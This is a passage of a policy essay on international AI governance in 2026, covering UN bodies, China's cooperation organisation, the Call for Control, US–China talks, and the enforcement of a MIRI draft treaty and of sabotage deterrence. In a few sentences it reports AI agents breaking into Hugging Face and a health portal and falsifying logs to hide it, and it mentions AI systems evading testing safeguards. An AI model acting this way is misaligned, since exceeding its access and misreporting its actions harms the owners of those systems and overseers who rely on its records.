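When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, including China. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Since the panel can only advise, the vote suggests that the United States objects to any UN role in governing AI.

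The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly had designed it for governments, companies and researchers to exchange views, and to end with a summary by the co-chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. Attending committed a government to nothing, so attendance is poor evidence of support for a body that could make decisions.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

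China proposed its own AI organisation in July 2025, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai. Arab48 (2026), a Palestinian news site, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. The founders it names include no European Union member.

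The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization seem to have promised very little. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, the organisation will uphold the UN Charter, promote cooperation and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The report mentions no limits on AI models, no inspections and no penalties.

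These 29 signatures show that China can attract a sizeable group to an organisation it leads, which could matter later if the organisation begins writing technical standards and other agreements give them force, as happened with international food standards. The signatures do not show that 29 states would accept a global decision process.

### The Call for Control

The most ambitious text that a group of leaders has endorsed came from Norway and Finland on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real computer systems. It makes three requests:

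1. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

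The proposed institution would have more authority than the UN panel but much less than a global decision process. It would bring governments together when AI reached a dangerous level, but the Call does not give it the power to order anyone to stop. The leaders asked states only to "explore" creating it.

The Call's official page lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some press lists included France, but the official one does not. The United States, China, India, Britain, Japan and South Korea are also missing, though the Call remains open to other leaders.

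Kazakhstan endorsed the Call two months after signing the agreement for China's organisation, so at least one government either does not see the two as rivals or does not yet want to choose between them.

### Why the United States refuses

"I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," President Trump told reporters after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in late September, according to The Irish Times. Truman was also unwilling to give up a lead in 1946.

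This explains why Trump would not share American technology, but it is a weaker reason for refusing oversight. A country can report accidents, or let outside experts test a model, without giving a rival the means to build one. Inspections could still reveal secrets, though, and a limit on training would hurt the leading country most if it expected to stay ahead.

The administration also objects to international authority as such. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the same week that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". If China caught up, Trump's first reason would be much weaker, but this objection would remain.

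Trump has not been entirely consistent about regulation. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* quotes him telling CBS that he was not against guardrails but did not want them to leave the United States second to China. After meeting Xi again in November, he said both of them wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that on the same trip he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he accepts rules that the American government writes for itself or agrees directly with Xi, but rejects rules made by a wider body.

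### What China supports

China says it wants the United Nations to govern AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework" soon. A few days later, a reporter asked a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He called the UN the main channel, but Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he also wanted those talks to continue.

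China has given up little so far by supporting the UN. If decisions require consensus, any country can block one, so a UN body could not overrule China. And as long as the United States opposes such a body, China can support it without having to say what limits or inspections it would accept.

Fu also accused the organisers of Pax Silica of building "exclusive small circles" and forcing countries to pick sides. The United States leads this partnership, which it launched in December 2025 to make supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and India.

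China may have stayed out of the Call for a related reason, since its government had no part in launching it and already had its own organisation. China may also dislike the Call's references to verification and capability thresholds, since it refused to sign a text about thresholds in 2024. The Call does not seem to conflict with China's stated support for the UN, because it asks UN members to explore a new institution.

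### India and smaller states

India signed the declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris and hosted the New Delhi summit, but it has been more cautious about military AI. It attended the military summits of 2023 and 2024 but endorsed neither outcome, and it was not among the first countries to support the Call. In 2025 its government decided to rely mainly on existing laws to regulate AI at home. India also joined Pax Silica during the New Delhi summit, which suggests that it currently cares more about access to chips and investment than about a global regulator.

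Singapore has gone further than most countries. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the UN's approach to climate change. He also suggested an international institution to set technical standards. Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates all belong to Pax Silica and endorsed the Call, so working with the United States on chips has not stopped them from supporting rules it opposes.

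Smaller states can support a global body fairly easily, since few of them have companies that it would restrict. They also worry about access to AI. According to World Journal, in June the American government temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models. The Call's endorsers asked for stronger oversight that would not widen the gap in access between countries. A government in Kenya or Moldova might care about that gap at least as much as about catastrophic risk.

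### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have made more progress in talks with each other than in larger groups. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In September 2026 the two governments added AI to their regular trade negotiations and held the first dialogue on it there, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The arrangement is not limited to systems more capable than people, although the White House uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

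Recent accidents show why the US and China might want a channel for AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might mistake it for an American attack.

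A government told through the channel that an attack was an accident would need evidence, such as the agent's records, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. The channel would work best if both governments had agreed beforehand on what evidence to share.

The United States and China had not settled even simpler details in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one told the other.

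On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said he wanted the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He proposed no limits on development. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he also did not say whether the channel was working yet.

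The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the governments then scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, and neither side is known to have announced a result.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This agreement goes further than the one in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden said that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*).

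The new understanding is weaker than it sounds. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) refers only to preventing security risks and keeping AI "under human control". Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

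Both armies already have strong reasons to keep commanders in charge of major operations, so the two leaders may have given up little. The promise could still reassure each side that the other would not let a machine make a decision about war, but only if the leaders define it more clearly.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Yet the Chinese account of the summit promised greater cooperation on AI. Competition has not stopped the two governments from talking, but it seems to have kept the talks away from anything that would slow either of them down.

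Some American experts expect the United States and China to agree to little more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thought Trump found it easier to approve the talks because he was confident in the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

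### Where support falls away

The table puts the main texts in rough order, starting with those that ask least of a government.

| Text | What it asks | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on spreading AI's benefits | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Accepting that a UN body will give advice | 117 votes to 2 | No | Yes |
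| Paris statement, 2025 | General principles | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Acknowledging serious risks and studying them together | 28 countries and the European Union | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul statement, 2024 | Working towards shared risk thresholds | 27 countries and the European Union | Yes | No |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | Human responsibility, testing and oversight of military AI | 35 of 85 countries present | No | No |
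| Call for Control, 2026 | Mandatory testing, and exploring an institution that could support verification | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |

The more demanding texts generally have less support, but the totals are not strictly comparable. Britain invited only a small group of governments to Bletchley, and the 28 that signed were almost all of them, while the 35 that signed at A Coruña were a minority. The Call was only a few months old in December 2026 and could still gain supporters.

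The two leading countries refused texts for different reasons. China signed general statements but usually declined to sign texts that mentioned thresholds or detailed military practice. The United States signed the Seoul statement under Biden but rejected two texts that required less under Trump. A government's willingness to cooperate can therefore change at an election, which makes it harder for China to rely on a long-term American promise.

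States will sometimes sign an AI agreement even when it is legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened a binding convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Its parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But they may exempt national security, and the convention sets no limit on how powerful a model can be. The United States has not ratified it, and China has not signed. As Downs and colleagues would predict, governments accepted a binding treaty more readily because it did not restrict what they most wanted to protect.

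Much of the support for stronger rules comes from states that would give up little. The MIRI draft depends most on the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and of these only the Netherlands endorsed the Call. Dutch support matters more than that of most other endorsers because chip-makers depend on ASML's machines. But the Dutch government has agreed only to explore an institution, a much smaller commitment than promising to stop selling those machines to a country that refuses to join one.

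## Enforcing an AI decision against a state that refuses

Even if the Netherlands agreed to withhold chip-making machines from a state that broke a global AI rule, someone would have to discover the violation and convince the Dutch government that it was real. Governments would then have to agree on a response, carry it out and bear the consequences. The MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would lead a ban on superintelligence, covers these steps in unusual detail. Its procedure could probably stop a small state, but it would fail if the violator were the United States or China.

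### Noticing a violation

Training a very large model in secret is difficult because it takes thousands of specialised chips. A government that hid 16,000 H100s could reach the draft's strict limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 18 hours. The chips would cost around 500 million dollars at 2025 prices and draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, as much power as several thousand homes use. Sales records, electricity use or heat from the building could reveal the site. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies to combine such clues with inspections and tips from employees.

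Other violations leave fewer traces:

| Activity | What could reveal it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large secret data centre | Chip sales, power use, heat | More efficient chips, which need less power for the same work |
| Training a forbidden model in a declared data centre | Inspectors, cameras and network traffic | Flaws in remote monitoring systems |
| Using an existing model for forbidden research | Records of what the chips were doing | Its similarity to ordinary use |
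| Inventing better training methods | Interviews, employment records, whistleblowers | The small number of people and computers it may need |

Network traffic is useful because, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore let a data centre keep its chips but require slow cables between them. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote monitoring is secure enough yet, so they would keep inspectors on site or have the chips switched off until it improves.

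Research is the hardest activity to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Intelligence agencies might notice if many of them left to work in a military laboratory, but could easily miss a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers to detect such research, and members would have to offer them and their families asylum.

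Inspections also risk exposing secrets. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether the facility was following the rules. That could protect the secrets, but each government would have to trust an inspector that its rival might have tampered with.

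### Proving it and deciding what to do

Under the draft, a suspicion would lead to a decision as follows:

1. A member reports its concern to the suspected state, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body.
2. The suspected state acknowledges the report within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the site. The state must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials can search anyone leaving.
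4. The Council decides whether the state has broken the agreement. It can demand more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

Without delays, inspectors could arrive about a week after the first report. That is too slow for runs just over the strict limit, which the 16,000 chips would finish long before then, but fast enough for very large runs if someone notices them early. A run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the same chips about 75 days, so if someone reported it on the first day, inspectors would arrive before it was a tenth complete.

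The draft makes a violation easier to prove because it doesn't require proof of intent. Any unapproved development that exceeds the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the government says it was for. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted a similar rule for uranium mines in 1946.

The Council would still need evidence, and some of the best might come from spies whom a government is unwilling to expose. The draft tries to encourage members to share intelligence by protecting the secrets they pass on. But members that never saw the original intelligence might reasonably doubt claims based on it, given the false claims about Iraq's weapons.

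### From sanctions to destruction

The draft's coercive measures become more severe in roughly this order:

1. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
2. They sabotage the project with cyberattacks.
3. They intercept or seize its chips.
4. They disable or destroy its hardware and buildings, by military force if necessary.

The draft calls the last three "Protective Actions" and treats them as a last resort, though a government could skip the earlier steps in an emergency. A member could attack without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence and its response was necessary and proportionate. It would also have to publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

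Scher and colleagues base the use of force against a state that refuses on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That basis is doubtful, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's nuclear reactor in 1981. Treaty members could agree to tolerate such strikes among themselves, but a treaty cannot take away a non-party's right to defend itself.

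Recent events suggest that data centres are easy to hit. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities on 1 March 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* describes this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of Amazon's size. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

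Iran was already at war and was not enforcing anything, so the attack is weak evidence about whether a government would bomb a data centre in peacetime. But it shows that ordinary people may depend on the buildings an enforcer wants to destroy.

Destroying the hardware might also come too late, because a finished model is a set of files that its owners can copy and move before an attack. The enforcers would then need inspectors to look for copies in a country they had just bombed. That country may refuse to cooperate, as Iran did when it suspended cooperation with nuclear inspectors after the 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites.

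### The twelve-month exit rule

A member could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to remove its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them, under supervision. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

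This rule is much stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea left while keeping its reactor and plutonium. But a government that leaves to build superintelligence has little reason to spend a year dismantling the machines it needs. The rule would work mainly on governments that wanted to leave for some other reason, or that feared an attack if they kept their chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to build and mention some stronger ones. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. These measures would not depend on a state's cooperation when it left, but governments would have to accept them years earlier, and the draft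 does not include them.

### If a small state breaks the limit

Suppose the 16,000 hidden chips are in a small country that belongs to the agreement and has no chip industry. Inspectors find that a shipment never reached its declared buyer, and satellites detect heat from a supposedly empty factory. The United States and China both feel threatened, so they approve an inspection, but the country's government refuses to let inspectors into the factory.

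The Council could easily find a violation. Members could then stop selling chips and spare parts to the offending country and freeze its money abroad, and the country could do little to hurt them in return. Leaders would know this beforehand, so most would probably never try to break the rules.

Sanctions could be too slow, though, because they usually take months or years to work and a very large training run would need only 75 days. If training had already started, the Council might have to move quickly to cyberattacks or force. The gentlest measures would be most useful earlier, while the country was still collecting chips.

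The country might also have a protector on the Council. Either member could shield an ally by refusing to approve the inspection, much as Russia shielded Syria from punishment over chemical weapons. A small state outside the agreement would have no duty to admit inspectors, but under MIRI's proposal members would still deny it chips and could disrupt its project.

### If the United States or China breaks the limit

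The same chips would be harder to notice in China, because it makes some of its own chips and has many lawful data centres. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which could include military ones.

If American intelligence found the site anyway and the United States asked for an inspection, the request would need the consent of China, one of the Council's two members. Nothing in the draft's articles on the Council, inspections or disputes requires an accused member to abstain. China could therefore block the inspection, and the procedure would stop before anyone had established the facts. Even if China agreed to a visit, it could reject individual inspectors, and the Council could not find China in violation without China's own vote. The United States could do the same if China accused it.

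The League of Nations kept Japan from blocking its verdict on Manchuria by not counting Japan's vote. Copying that rule would not be enough for a two-member Council, because the accuser would be the only judge. The Council would need more members. Even then, a verdict against a great power may achieve very little, as in 1933, when the League's verdict did not get Japan out of Manchuria.

If the Council were deadlocked, the United States could still act alone. The draft gives both governments everything the technical body learns and lets each do its own verification, so neither would depend on the other for evidence. But China could answer sanctions with its own, and an attack could lead to nuclear war. Jacob Stokes, the former official who listed such attacks as a last option, said in September 2026 that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence would justify them.

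Punishing the United States might be harder still. Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off its supply of new chips and chip-making machines, but Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence. Many European governments were unwilling even to criticise the United States openly over Venezuela.

The two countries would keep to the agreement mostly because they fear superintelligence and expect the other to resume racing or attack if they broke it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking steps it considers necessary for its security.

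### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on that threat from the beginning. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then openly attack its cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre.

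No international body would have to vote, so nobody could veto the response. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already exists because large data centres are so exposed. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building it normally and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They want governments to make the threat safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. The threat could also persuade rivals to accept inspections, since a state would rather show that a data centre was harmless than have it sabotaged.

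Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose drawing the red line for AI at the point where large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

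That example is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice a power cut, but AI systems could take over a company's research without outsiders knowing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the scheme depends on detecting dangerous progress and interrupting it in time. David Abecassis fears that the final stage might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would allow red lines to be set earlier if it proved shorter.

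Another objection is that the penalty is too small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its AI project whether it stops work or a rival sabotages the project, so a determined government might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a government would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that rivals could direct their threats at the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it implies that the threat may not stop one.

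Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three parts, using the United States as the leader and China as its rival:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70 percent |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 percent |
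| If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60 percent |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are personal judgements, and fairly small changes to them alter the result a lot. If each were 80 percent, the result would be 51 percent. Even if China were both frightened and capable of sabotage, the scheme could still fail because the United States refused to give in.

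*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a successful standoff would probably be temporary, since better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous systems easier to build. It adds that states in a standoff would want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals, and these traits could make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND recommends nearly the opposite in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks AI will advance gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will justify a war. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse, hide and harden its own. In his view, nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, while threats of sabotage give the advantage to whoever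 strikes first.

Hendrycks and Khoja say the dangers their critics describe exist in any race to superintelligence. They are right that rivals would fear one another even without their proposal, but governments can still choose whether to prepare attacks or promise not to make them.

Mazarr's plan would also make a ban harder to enforce. Hidden, well-protected data centres are safer from a nervous rival, but also harder for inspectors to find and for an enforcer to shut down. Delaney notices the same conflict in computer security. Someone who wants sabotage to remain possible should oppose the strongest protection for AI companies, even though weak protection could help criminals steal a dangerous model.

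### Abuse of enforcement power

An enforcer strong enough to compel the United States or China could compel anyone. The switches that Scher and colleagues mention would be effective because they would give an enforcer this power. If much of a country's economy ran on chips that others could turn off, whoever controlled the switches could also use them in a dispute over trade or territory.

The draft limits what an attacker may do. Members may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing land or resources or replacing a government. They must try to avoid harming civilians, and they must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. Any member can complain that another has misused its powers, and the Council can punish an attack it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

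These safeguards are weakest in the most dangerous cases. The attacker decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the review comes only after the damage. If the United States or China bombed a data centre in a small country on bad intelligence, it could veto any finding against itself. Small states would have accepted a duty not to retaliate without getting an impartial judge in return.

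A larger Council in which the attacker had no vote could review strikes more fairly. An independent technical panel could check the evidence beforehand, except in real emergencies. Both changes would slow enforcement, and the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. But without these changes, other countries would have good reason to suspect that the agreement was a licence for the two strongest members to attack.

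Inspections could also be abused. The United States and China would receive the technical body's information unfiltered, including the locations of other members' data centres. The draft tries to limit intrusion by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country and by protecting commercial and military secrets. These limits may not do much to reassure governments that have watched the attacks on Iran.

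Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it. Someone who thinks it is decades away would have more reason to worry about the surveillance, which would begin immediately.

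### Enforcement inside a country's borders

A state can also break an AI agreement unintentionally, if its own officials or companies ignore the rules. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes that national regulators enforce the rules, with enough independence to halt training runs and revoke licences. Such independence is unlikely in China, where regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party.

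After China's central government introduced a clean-air plan in 2013, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Their careers depended partly on economic growth. The situation improved only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A province that had attracted a leading AI company might protect it in the same way.

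A company could cheat without help from officials, for example by training several parts of a model separately, each below the limit, and combining them later. Inspectors who checked only the paperwork for each run might never notice.

China's civil nuclear industry is a more hopeful example. It has a good safety record, and its regulators, though not independent either, are technically competent and work with international inspectors. An AI agreement could therefore call for competent regulators and outside checks in China, rather than independent regulators, which its political system does not allow. Providing training and equipment to local officials could also help, and would let foreign experts see how the rules worked in practice.

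The United States would have different problems, because its most advanced AI belongs to private companies with far more money and technical knowledge than the agencies that would supervise them. Chatham House makes the same point about Europe, where the European Union set aside one billion euros to carry out its AI Act. By comparison, industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at 527 billion dollars worldwide.

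American courts might also object to a ban on research. Since 1946 the United States has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether this rule violates the right to free speech. AI researchers would probably force the Court to decide, since the draft would prohibit them from publishing or even teaching some of their work.

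Other governments would have to work out whether a violation was deliberate. Sanctions might persuade a cheating government to comply, but they would be less effective with one that was struggling to control a province or a powerful company. That government might need help or more time. The MIRI draft would give either government five days to explain itself.
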